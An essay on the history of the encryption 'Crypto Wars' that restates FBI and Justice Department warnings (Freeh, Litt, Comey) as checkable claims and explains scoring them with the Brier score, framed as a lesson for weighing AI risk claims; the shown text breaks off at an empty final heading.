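# Checking official warnings about encryption against outcomes, and what the results mean for weighing AI risk claims

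## The encryption dispute and the idea of checking its forecasts

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the early 1990s, police and intelligence agencies, first in the United States and later in Britain and the European Union, have warned that strong encryption in ordinary products would shut investigators out of criminals' messages and leave serious crimes unsolved. Most of them asked for a guaranteed way in for police with a warrant. Cryptographers, technology companies and privacy groups replied that any such way in would also let in thieves and hostile states. The dispute has continued, with pauses, ever since, and its participants call it the Crypto Wars.

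The agencies mostly did not get their remedy, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts about encryption with what happened without it. Warnings from bodies with a stake in the answer can seldom be checked this way. Often they have no date, or a government acts on them and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Warnings about artificial intelligence are currently hard to check for similar reasons. The companies, governments and campaign groups that issue them all have something to gain or lose from the public's reaction, and the most serious warnings are about future events.

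### What police can intercept and what they can read

The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key, measured in bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key in turn, and each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a single personal computer could try them all in days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times. A machine that needed three days for the short key would need more than 10²⁴ years for the long one. Strong encryption is scrambling that nobody without the key can undo with any realistic amount of computing, although a design flaw or a stolen key can still defeat it.

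A wiretap is the live interception of calls or messages, normally under a court order. Suppose a man under investigation writes to his brother, "Bring the van at nine." If he sends this as an ordinary text message, the phone company carries it in readable form and can give police a copy. If he sends it over WhatsApp, police can still intercept the data in transit, and WhatsApp can still tell them which accounts were in contact and when. But neither police nor WhatsApp can read the intercepted message, because end-to-end encryption gives only the sender and the recipient the keys to decrypt it. Police can read the message if they seize and unlock one of the brothers' phones.

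Lawful access means the ability of police with a warrant to read data or messages in usable form. The definition includes "in usable form" because police can have a valid warrant and a working interception, as in the brothers' case, and still have nothing they can use. The FBI calls it "going dark" when it loses the technical ability to read what it has legal authority to read.

Stored data raises the same problem. Apple offers an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection for iCloud, its online storage service. The setting creates and keeps the keys on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot open the account even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Without the setting, Apple holds keys to much of the same material and can hand it over.

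The agencies originally proposed key escrow, also called key recovery. A third party keeps a copy of the key, and police can obtain that copy with legal authority. The encryption stays strong against everyone else as long as the copies stay safe.

### From the Clipper chip to the order against Apple

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed building key escrow into telephones with the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones, had developed the chip. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, combine them, decrypt the block and listen. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how to defeat this.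 Only a 16-bit checksum protected the block, so it would take about 65,000 random tries on average to find a fake block that the receiving chip accepted but police couldn't use. The Department of Justice was the chip's only significant customer, and the project was over by 1996.

The government also used export law to restrict encryption. American rules classed encryption software with munitions, and companies needed an individual licence to sell it abroad if the key was longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore released an American edition of its web browser with strong encryption and an international edition with weak encryption. The strong edition was so inconvenient to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weak one. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and the Commerce Department greatly simplified the remaining rules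 in 2000.

The argument revived after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the extent of the agency's surveillance. In 2014 Apple and Google redesigned their phones so that only the user's passcode would unlock the data, which meant the companies could no longer unlock it for police. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple contested the order, and the FBI eventually paid an outside party to break into the phone. WhatsApp finished extending end-to-end encryption to all its users that April. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. The European Commission now estimates that around 70 percent of popular chat platforms have end-to-end encryption.

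Britain has gone further than the United States in compelling companies to help. Its law allows ministers to issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to keep the ability to assist investigations. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), ruled on challenges by Apple and two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty. The judges confirmed that the government had given Apple such a notice. Martin recounts that officials had refused to say so for almost two years. Apple had already pulled back Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Martin describes a complete withdrawal, while Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) dates the restriction to February 2025 and refers to new users.

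The text of the notice remains secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest on the site anoni.net, reports that the parties are working towards a full hearing in the first half of 2027 and that customers outside Britain could still turn the setting on as of 21 November. The government argues that a judge should be able to authorise a search of online data, just as a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car.

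One of two separate efforts under way in the European Union is a regulation against child sexual abuse material, which opponents call Chat Control. The Commission's 2022 draft extended scanning to encrypted messages. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded those messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), another anoni.net digest. An interim rule adopted in July lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted apps remain exempt.

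That exemption is less secure than it looked in the summer. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that the Irish presidency of the EU Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software on the phone inspects a message before encrypting it. The European Parliament instead wants compulsory detection orders aimed at suspects. The negotiators have until 8 December and are still far from agreement.

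The other effort concerns police access to data in general. A European Commission roadmap (2025) scheduled a further "Technology Roadmap" for 2026 to identify ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data without harming security. The original roadmap also aims for new data-retention duties and easier cross-border interception, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Commission also plans to support research into new decryption capacity for Europol, the EU's police agency, for use after 2030. The Commission maintains that its measures so far neither limit nor weaken encryption.

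### Why the dispute can serve as a test

The agencies' warnings were mostly conditional. They argued that a certain harm would follow if they did not have guaranteed access. Later events can test such a forecast only where that access was in fact missing. If a government guarantees access and the harm does not occur, the forecast may have been right and the remedy effective, or the forecast may have been wrong from the start.

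The United States never mandated key escrow. Clipper was voluntary for private buyers. The government then offered easier export terms to companies that built in key recovery, but strong software without it spread anyway. A 2016 bill from Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein would probably have outlawed most strong encryption, but it never became law. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein asked for company-held keys in 2017, calling this "responsible encryption", and senators threatened legislation at a 2019 hearing, but neither led to a mandate. The condition in the forecasts was therefore largely met in the country where officials pressed them earliest.

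It was not fully met. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone carriers to build their networks so that police can tap them, so ordinary calls stayed open to wiretaps throughout the period. But the law does not require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. Export controls also held back strong encryption in mass-market products until about 2000, so the absence of the predicted harm in the 1990s is weak evidence about what happens when everybody has it. For phones and messaging, the forecasts can be properly tested only from 2014 onward.

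Agencies also found ways to get at encrypted data without a mandate. The documents Snowden leaked describe Bullrun, a covert NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. When Apple refused to help unlock the San Bernardino phone, the FBI bought access elsewhere. Cloud backups are another, unintended route when the provider holds the keys. In Britain, the remedy has been partly in force since early 2025, at least for iCloud, because of the notice to Apple.

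These exceptions matter more when the predicted harm did not appear, because an official can fairly reply that partial access helped to prevent it. If the harm appeared despite that access, the forecast looks even better.

### What each party stood to gain

An interested institution is one that gains or loses money, powers or standing depending on whether people believe its forecast. By this definition, nearly every prominent participant in the encryption dispute belongs to one.

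The FBI stood to gain a legal power to demand readable data, along with funds for the technical work. The warning also lets any police force blame unsolved cases on a product's design. The NSA's interest was more divided. Strong exported encryption makes it harder for the agency to read foreign traffic, but the agency also has a duty to protect American communications, which requires the same encryption. In Britain, the police, the security services and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, benefit from the notices that ministers can issue. The agencies' standing is also at risk. Martin quotes Jeremy Fleming, a former GCHQ director, who argued in 2025 that they needed more openness to protect their "license to operate".

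Europol stands to benefit from its own warnings about encryption, though that does not make them wrong. The European Commission relies on Europol's 2025 threat assessment for the claim that criminals increasingly use end-to-end encrypted apps, and Europol is to receive the new decryption capacity. In June 2026 the Commission also proposed doubling the agency's staff and widening its data powers, as Stanciuc reported in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (2026).

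Technology companies had sales to protect. In the 1990s, American manufacturers could expect foreign buyers to avoid their phones if the US government held the encryption keys, and after 2013 Apple and Google had to win back customers' trust. Holding no keys also spares a company much of the cost and embarrassment of answering warrants. Firms that break into locked phones for police profit from the stalemate, since they would lose work if police could open the phones without them.

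Privacy groups depend on donations and on public attention to the threats they describe, which gives them an incentive to issue warnings. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, from March 2025, presents its case against the British government as a fight against dangerous and intrusive surveillance, on a website that also asks for donations. The German outlet netzpolitik.org placed an appeal in the middle of Reuter's article on the scanning talks, openly stating that it was still 365,719 euros short and wanted the money so it could sound the alarm next year as well.

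Claims from a group with a stake in the encryption dispute call for care, but the stake is a poor reason to ignore them. Detectives know better than anyone how often a locked phone stops them, and Apple's engineers know best what a second key would do to their system. The groups with the most to gain often have the best information, so their past accuracy is worth measuring.

### Four claims inside one warning

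A typical warning about encryption runs several predictions together. Separating them gives four claims, each of which depends on different evidence.

| Claim | What it predicts | Where evidence would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Criminals will use strong encryption | Seized devices, intercepted traffic, default settings of popular apps |
| Access | Police will lose the ability to read what they may lawfully read | Counts of wiretaps and devices that police could not decrypt |
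| Case | Investigations and prosecutions will fail for that reason | Charges, convictions, abandoned inquiries |
| Crime | Serious crime will rise, or more of it will go unpunished | Crime rates and clearance rates over time |

It is easy to move from an adoption claim to an access claim. The European Commission cites Europol on criminals' growing use of encrypted apps, then says that "as a result" encryption increasingly keeps police from critical evidence. Support for the first claim, about adoption, does not establish the second, about access.

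Adoption is the easiest of the four to forecast correctly. Once WhatsApp encrypted everyone's messages, criminals who used it became users of strong encryption without choosing to. They may stay because it is convenient. Martin recalls that two GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned that police had a way into one. If so, criminals use whatever encryption comes with the popular app, and their use of it is weak evidence that they especially want secrecy.

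Police can also sometimes recover an encrypted message, because the recipient may cooperate, a backup may be readable, or a specialist firm may open the phone. Where they can't, prosecutors may still convict on location records, bank transfers or a witness's testimony. But counting only failed prosecutions could understate the harm to investigations, because it may miss inquiries that detectives abandon early for lack of readable evidence.

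Each added claim also makes the whole chain less likely to be true. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, provided that the one before it holds, should give all four together a chance of about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Being right about adoption is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about crime. Crime rates also depend on policing, drug markets and the age of the population, among other things. A rise after 2014 would not by itself show that encryption was to blame, and a fall would not rule out that police had lost access and that some victims' cases had failed as a result.

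## What officials forecast, restated as claims that can be checked

American officials made most of their forecasts about encryption in testimony to Congress, and many of the prepared texts survive. These texts are good evidence of what officials predicted but weaker evidence of what was happening in investigations, because officials wrote them to win an argument over legislation. Robert Litt, a deputy assistant attorney general who opposed a bill to lift export controls, openly told a House subcommittee that the Justice Department had "a vital stake in the country's encryption policy" (Litt, 1997, *Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt*).

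### Freeh and the Justice Department, 1995 to 1997

On 30 March 1995 Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told a House subcommittee that unless the encryption issue was resolved soon, police would not be able to decipher criminals' conversations. Drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would then use the phone "with impunity". *Encrypt At Your Own Risk* (Meeks, 1995), a newsletter article hostile to the FBI, quotes part of this testimony and three later appearances. On 27 April Freeh told senators that encryption endangered the future usefulness of court-authorised wiretaps. On 3 May he said the country would have no effective counterterrorism strategy unless it solved the encryption problem. On 11 May he asked for a "trap door and key under some judge's authority".

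The next year he extended the forecast from eavesdropping to prosecution. Freeh (1996), in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, told a Senate committee that without prompt decryption, police "will not be able to effectively investigate or prosecute society's most dangerous felons". In the best-known version, on 9 July 1997, Freeh (1997) said in *Encryption* that widespread use of robust encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He added that law enforcement was unanimous about this, but conceded that key recovery would not stop every criminal from using something else.

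The Justice Department made a similar forecast that March. In *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*, Litt (1997) argued that if unbreakable encryption spread, wiretaps and searches of seized computers "would be nullified", and the harm to law enforcement and domestic security "could be devastating". He said the threat to public safety would "increase proportionately" as encryption became an ordinary part of mass-market products.

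Freeh supported his July 1997 forecast by reporting that encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. These numbers are so small that, if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Litt told Congress that federal and state courts had authorised more than a thousand electronic surveillance orders in 1995. If Freeh's five were among them, encryption frustrated fewer than one in 200. The FBI's own rate would have been higher, since it ran only some of those wiretaps.

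The other figures were for computers. Over three years, cases involving "encryption and/or password protection" rose from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of the cases with electronically stored information. The percentages imply that the total grew from about 1,000 cases to about 2,000, so some of the sevenfold rise came from police seizing more computers. Freeh's category was also wider than encryption, because a password can block login and still leave the data on the disk readable to an examiner.

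### Comey's warnings from 2014

By the autumn of 2014, Apple and Google were giving up the ability to unlock their customers' phones, and locked phones had become officials' main worry. In *Going Dark*, a speech at the Brookings Institution think tank, FBI director Comey (2014) predicted that "sophisticated criminals will come to count on" such products. He suggested that if locked devices became the norm, homicide cases "could be stalled", suspects "could walk free" and child exploitation might go undiscovered or unprosecuted.

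Comey described five investigations that depended on evidence from a phone. One was the murder of a 12-year-old boy in Louisiana, and in another a recovered video cleared several Kansas teenagers of rape. Comey acknowledged that police had obtained the evidence in all five. The cases show how valuable phone evidence can be, but not how often police fail to get it. Comey said the FBI was seeing "more and more cases" in which it could not crack the password, but he gave no number.

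In July 2015, Comey and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a written statement, *Going Dark* (Yates and Comey, 2015), warning of "ongoing, significant impacts" on the government's ability to identify, stop and prosecute offenders. Their main example was a truck driver who had filmed himself assaulting his girlfriend. In this case too, police had opened the phone, and the jury convicted him.

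Comey was more exact under questioning. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, *Going Dark* (2015), Senator John Cornyn asked him to state unequivocally that Americans would die unless the problem was solved. Comey declined, saying "I do not want to scare people". He was certain that on the current course his ability to do his most important job, stopping terrorism, would be "materially diminished in the not-too-distant future", and he added that this was already happening. The refusal is to Comey's credit as a forecaster, because a yes would have helped the FBI's case and he evidently did not think he could support it.

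He also forecast that the country was moving "inexorably" towards universal strong encryption. Yates called cases in which investigators needed an encrypted message "relatively rare but critically important". Jackie Lacey, the Los Angeles district attorney, was blunter. In a letter that Senator Dianne Feinstein read out, Lacey wrote that if phone evidence stayed out of reach, "crimes will go unsolved, criminals will go free".

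### Coding the warnings

The table breaks the main official statements into the four steps of adoption, access, case and crime. The last column lists a measure that could test each one, although the officials proposed none.

| Warning | Step | Condition | Time limit | Size | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeh, March 1995: police cannot decipher criminals' calls | Access | Issue not resolved "soon" | None | All such calls, by implication | Share of wiretaps police cannot decrypt |
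| Freeh, July 1996: police cannot effectively investigate or prosecute the worst criminals | Case | No prompt decryption | None | "Effectively" | Charges and convictions in cases where police met encryption |
| Litt, March 1997: wiretaps and computer searches nullified | Access | Unbreakable encryption proliferates | None | Total | Share of wiretaps and seized computers that yield readable evidence |
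| Litt, March 1997: threat to public safety rises | Crime | Encryption becomes ordinary in mass-market products | None | In proportion to its spread | Rates of serious crime, as a rough stand-in for "threat" |
| Freeh, July 1997: drug lords, spies and terrorists communicate with impunity | Adoption and access | "Uncrackable" encryption in wide use | None | None | Share of intercepted criminal messages police cannot read |
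| Freeh, July 1997: ability to fight crime devastated | Case and crime | Wide use of robust encryption without key recovery | "Ultimately" | "Devastate" | Share of serious crimes that police solve |
| Comey, October 2014: sophisticated criminals rely on default encryption | Adoption | Phones encrypt by default | None | None | Settings and apps on seized phones |
| Comey, October 2014: homicide cases stall and suspects walk free | Case | Locked devices become "the norm" | None | None ("could") | Homicide inquiries that stopped at a locked phone |
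| Comey at the Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2015: encryption covers all papers and communications | Adoption, by everyone | Current trend continues | None | Universal | Share of phones and messages encrypted by default |
| Comey at the Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2015: FBI less able to stop terrorism | Access | "Current course and speed" | "Not-too-distant future" | "Materially" | Terrorism inquiries with messages the FBI could not read |

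None of the ten forecasts says when it would come true, so events can confirm them but never refute them. Someone who checked Freeh's 1997 forecast in 2007 and found police still solving crimes could not have called it wrong, because "ultimately" sets no deadline.

The words officials used for the size of the harm are also hard to check. Suppose police solved 65 percent of homicides before encryption spread and 60 percent afterwards. That would mean many more unsolved killings, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to call it devastation. Freeh set no threshold, so his supporters and critics can each choose one after seeing the result.

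Comey's "could" is even harder to score. One stalled homicide inquiry would make his statement true, but it would arguably be true even if no inquiry stalled, because something that could happen may never happen. Litt and Comey were both less firm about the later steps, on which the public-safety case for a mandate mostly depends, than about the early ones. Litt said tools *would* be nullified and the harm *could* be devastating. Comey said criminals *will* come to count on encryption and suspects *could* walk free. Freeh and Lacey were bolder, and Freeh's forecasts would be the easiest to score if he had given dates and amounts.

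The conditions also changed between statements. In *The Impact of Encryption on Public Safety*, delivered in September 1997, Freeh (1997) repeated much of his July text but replaced "non-key recovery" with "unbreakable". A product with robust encryption, no key recovery and an exploitable flaw elsewhere in its design meets the July condition, but arguably not the September one.

Litt's "nullified" is the closest thing in the table to a bold, testable claim, if read literally to mean that wiretaps and computer searches will stop producing evidence once unbreakable encryption is common. A few years of productive wiretaps would refute that, and official counts now exist to check it. A more generous reading is that police will get nothing from the particular messages they cannot decrypt, which is true by definition. Litt's own example, a wiretap that picks up only "an unintelligible jumble of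 noises or symbols", fits this reading better.

A scorer can make some of these claims checkable by adding missing details. For example, Freeh's forecast might become a claim that within ten years after strong encryption without key recovery becomes standard on phones, the share of homicides that American police solve will be at least ten percentage points lower than before. But Freeh never agreed to the ten years or the ten points, so if that claim proved false, it would count only partly against him.

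Officials were more precise about their remedy. "We believe that key recovery encryption will become the worldwide standard," Litt told Congress in March 1997. He reasoned that products with key recovery would not work with products that lacked it, so even criminals would need key recovery products to deal with banks. Freeh had made the same argument in 1996, on the condition that such products became widespread. Litt gave no date either, but the outcome he predicted is observable, and strong software without key recovery became the norm instead. Litt also predicted that if the United States ended its export controls, many countries would restrict imports or domestic use. That prediction can be checked against foreign laws passed after the United States relaxed its rules in 2000.

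Another of Litt's claims failed within sixteen months. He cited a National Security Agency estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would need, on average, a year and 87 days to find a single 56-bit key. In July 1998 a team funded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours. According to *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999), the team's machine cost less than $250,000 and tested almost 100 billion keys a second. At that speed, the average search would take about four days. The agency may have had a general-purpose computer in mind, but its estimate still made code-breaking look far more expensive than it was, which suited the department's argument. Litt's larger point still held, because longer keys made this kind of search impractical.

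### The Denning and Baugh survey

Only one projection from the 1990s warnings included a starting number and a growth rate. It came from a survey that Dorothy Denning and William Baugh conducted in early 1997 for the National Strategy Information Center, a Washington think tank. Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Baugh was a former FBI assistant director then working for a defence contractor.

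Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, say they emailed a questionnaire to members of two professional lists, one for high-tech crime investigators and one for intelligence specialists, and to many individuals, some of whom passed it on. They also gathered material from the FBI, from people at an FBI conference on computer crime and from informal conversations. Williams (1997), in *Dorothy and the four Horseman*, posted the questionnaire to a cryptography mailing list. The questionnaire asked investigators whether they had encountered encryption in any case, what kind it was, how they had dealt with it and how the case had ended. It also asked what they expected if encryption became part of standard products. Recipients had less than four weeks to reply.

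Most of the investigations they heard about "were not stopped by encryption". Suspects handed over the key, or police found it on a disk, guessed the password or exploited a flaw elsewhere in the system. In other cases printed documents, witnesses or unencrypted files were enough. One data recovery company reported success with 80 to 85 percent of mass-market software.

The findings weaken some of the officials' examples. Freeh and Litt had both cited Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Ramzi Yousef, who plotted to blow up American airliners over Asia. Investigators decrypted the files in both cases. Ames's key was his Russian code name, and Denning and Baugh judged that prosecutors could have convicted Yousef on unencrypted evidence alone. Even when police broke the encryption, it delayed some investigations by months or years, and in a few cases agencies spent hundreds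 of thousands of dollars on decryption.

Encryption derailed two investigations of intellectual property theft and one of counterfeiting. In 1996, police in the Denver area suspended an inquiry into the suspected molestation of an 11-year-old boy, who had killed himself, because they could not open his encrypted personal organiser. The Denver case satisfies the weakest reading of the warning Comey gave 18 years later, that a locked device might leave child exploitation unprosecuted.

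Denning and Baugh's sample was not random, and they did not present it as exhaustive. Investigators with a story about encryption had the most reason to reply, and police organisations were campaigning for key recovery at the time. Both facts should have inflated the number of failures, which makes the main finding more credible. The sample could also be biased the other way, because a detective who dropped an inquiry early may never have thought of it as an encryption case. The finding covers searches of computers, not wiretaps. Police can ask a suspect for the key to a seized disk, but they can't do the same during a wiretap without revealing it.

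Denning and Baugh expected the success rate to fall as companies fixed their mistakes and used longer keys. They also expected adoption to depend on what companies built into popular products, because many criminals would use whatever came with the machine. That fits well with what happened when WhatsApp encrypted everyone's messages nineteen years later.

### Working through the projection

The projection started from an FBI estimate that encryption had appeared in 5 to 6 percent of the 2,000 computer-forensics cases its examiners handled in 1996. Denning and Baugh applied the 5 percent figure to an estimate of all such cases in the country and got 250 to 500 encryption cases a year, which implies a national total of 5,000 to 10,000 forensics cases. They estimated that the number of encryption cases was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

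The projection has no end date. Extending it ten years multiplies the starting number by (1 + annual growth rate)¹⁰, which is about 58 at 50 percent growth and 1,024 at 100 percent.

| Cases a year at the start | After ten years at 50% growth | After ten years at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 14,400 | 256,000 |
| 500 | about 28,800 | 512,000 |

The highest result is more than 35 times the lowest, and nearly all of that spread comes from the growth rate. The range is so wide that the actual outcome would be unlikely to fall outside it. If the total number of forensics cases had stayed the same, every case would have involved encryption within four to seven and a half years. The forecast could therefore hold for a decade only if the number of computer examinations also multiplied, to more than half a million a year at the top of the range.

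The growth rate was reasonable given recent figures. Freeh's rise from 20 to 140 computer cases is about 91 percent a year if it covers three full years. But the figures covered few years, and his count included cases involving passwords.

The first hard data came in 1998, when the FBI's forensics laboratory began collecting a form on each examination. Denning and Baugh report that it received 299 forms between April and early December, of which 12, or 4 percent, recorded encryption. They suggest that the 1996 estimate may have been too high, that less skilled criminals may have started using computers, or that the early forms may have been unrepresentative. The sample is too small to show which explanation is right. The true share could plausibly be from about 2 to 7 percent, a range that includes the earlier estimate. The forms also can't be used to test the growth rate, because 299 forms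 in eight months clearly did not cover a caseload the FBI had put at 2,000 a year.

Passwords appeared 60 times on the same forms, five times as often as encryption. This casts some doubt on Freeh's combined figure of 140. Encryption would be most of that total by the FBI's estimate for 1996, but judging by the 1998 forms, passwords could have been the larger part.

Even a perfect count of cases "involving encryption" would test only the claim about adoption. Once phones encrypt by default, almost every seized phone adds to the count, so it rises sharply whether or not any investigation fails. Denning and Baugh told the Senate that "counting cases, however, is not enough". They asked for continuous records on wiretaps and computer searches, including national security wiretaps. For each case, they wanted to know what encryption police had met, whether and how police had broken it, whether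 the investigation had succeeded anyway, and how much money and time it had taken. Such records would have tested the access and case claims directly.

### How Denning's position changed

Denning mattered to the government because she was an academic, had written a standard textbook on cryptography, and supported key escrow when few other prominent cryptographers did. In a 1994 article, kept in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, she wrote that without key escrow, court-ordered wiretaps and seizures of records "could become tools of the past". She also wrote that the network could become a "safe haven for criminal and terrorist activity".

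By June 1997, after the survey, she had become much less certain. Discussing what to do with export controls, she told Will Rodger of the trade magazine *Inter@ctive Week*, "I don't know and I'm not sure that I ever knew." A mailing-list user, The Low Golden Willow (1997), forwarded his article in *Re*. Rodger explained her doubts by pointing to the growth of business on the internet and a report by cryptographers on the dangers of giving governments spare keys, rather than to the survey.

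Some readers concluded that Denning was about to change sides, but within days Denning (1997) wrote in *Declaration on Encryption Policy* that her position "has not changed". She still supported key recovery trials and most of the administration's programme, but she did not think that criminals' current use of encryption justified making key recovery compulsory. She wanted policy to rest on "hard data rather than speculation" as far as possible.

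*Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997), a newspaper report from 31 July, shows most clearly how Denning's shift was linked to her own results. According to Garfinkel, people had expected the survey report to call for tighter restrictions, but it made no policy recommendation beyond collecting data on cases and their outcomes. Denning told him that, if anything, she was now in "a greater state of questioning" about the right policy. Her shift carries more weight than the same doubts from a privacy group would, because she had defended key escrow in public for years and her co-author had been a senior FBI official, so neither had an obvious reason to play down the problem.

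Denning had not given up on key recovery, though. *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls* (McCullagh, 1997) describes a Senate hearing on 3 September at which she called it "a very attractive approach" and said that the problem for police would get worse without any controls. Law enforcement witnesses at the same hearing wanted a key escrow back door in every encryption product sold in the country, "like an airbag in a car". When Feinstein asked Denning whether she would support a mandatory system, she said no, because there was too little experience with key recovery and many people were "legitimately nervous". Six days later Freeh repeated his July forecast to the House intelligence committee, with the same figures.

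## How to score a warning about the worst case

Freeh, Litt and Comey never said how probable their forecasts were. Researchers need a stated probability to measure accuracy, because they compare it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who claims no knowledge and answers 50 percent every time will average 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have scored better by doing the same.

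### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an official privately believes that an event has probability p but tells Congress it has probability q. The official's expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The official's choice of q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so any exaggeration or understatement makes the expected score worse. If the official believes the probability is 20 percent, reporting 20 percent gives an expected score of 0.16, and reporting 60 percent gives 0.32. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the forecaster's real belief gets the best expected score (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*).

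Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, an official who believed the event had a 20 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting that belief and only 0.20 for saying the event was impossible.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Weather forecasters are well calibrated: when they give a 30 percent chance of showers, it rains about three times in ten, according to the article *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. But someone who says 30 percent every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is also perfectly calibrated, and their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

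Scoring political experts this way goes back largely to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected more than ten thousand predictions about 57 countries over fourteen years. According to Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, the experts' probabilities missed the observed frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points on average, and even the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than a fifth of the variation in outcomes. But Tetlock wrote the questions himself and asked for numbers, while anyone scoring the encryption warnings has to work from what people published in their own words.

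### Turning words into probabilities

If "will" means a 95 percent chance, a forecaster who says an event "will" happen scores 0.90 when it doesn't. If "could" means 30 percent, a forecaster who says it "could" happen scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, so an official can improve the score of a failed warning tenfold by writing "could" instead of "will."

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before the Crypto Wars. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an American intelligence estimate from March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording,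 and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent. No attack came, so the score for that sentence could be anything from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on whose probability is used.

A survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found that some words are much safer to translate into probabilities than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports that respondents most often read "will" as 100 percent, and 91 percent of them chose a figure within ten points of that. They most often read "could" as 50 percent, but only 60 percent of the analysts chose a figure within ten points of that, too few for Wark to count as a consensus.

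| Wording | Assumed probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" | 95% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| "Could", generous to the speaker | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "Could", commonest reading in Wark's survey | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Serious possibility", lowest reading among Kent's colleagues | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| "Serious possibility", highest reading | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

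Kent would have objected to assigning a number to "could". He listed it with "possible", which he wanted analysts to reserve for important events whose odds they could not estimate. If Comey used "could" in that sense when he said "suspects could walk free", nobody can score the warning.

Listeners tend to take "could" to mean more than "possible". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people use "can" for extreme outcomes but think those outcomes are probable. A speaker who says that homicide cases "could be stalled" may therefore lead an audience to expect stalled cases, and can still defend the statement as literally true if there are none. It seems fair to score such a statement twice, once on its literal meaning and once on what an ordinary listener would take it to mean.

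"Will" may be a professional habit more than a considered judgment of near-certainty. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, found it over 700 times in the key judgments of American estimates since the 1950s, more often than any other word expressing probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also notes that readers of such words underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. A reader who takes Freeh's "will" to mean 80 percent would cut the penalty for a miss from 0.90 to 0.64.

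### Why one missed warning proves little

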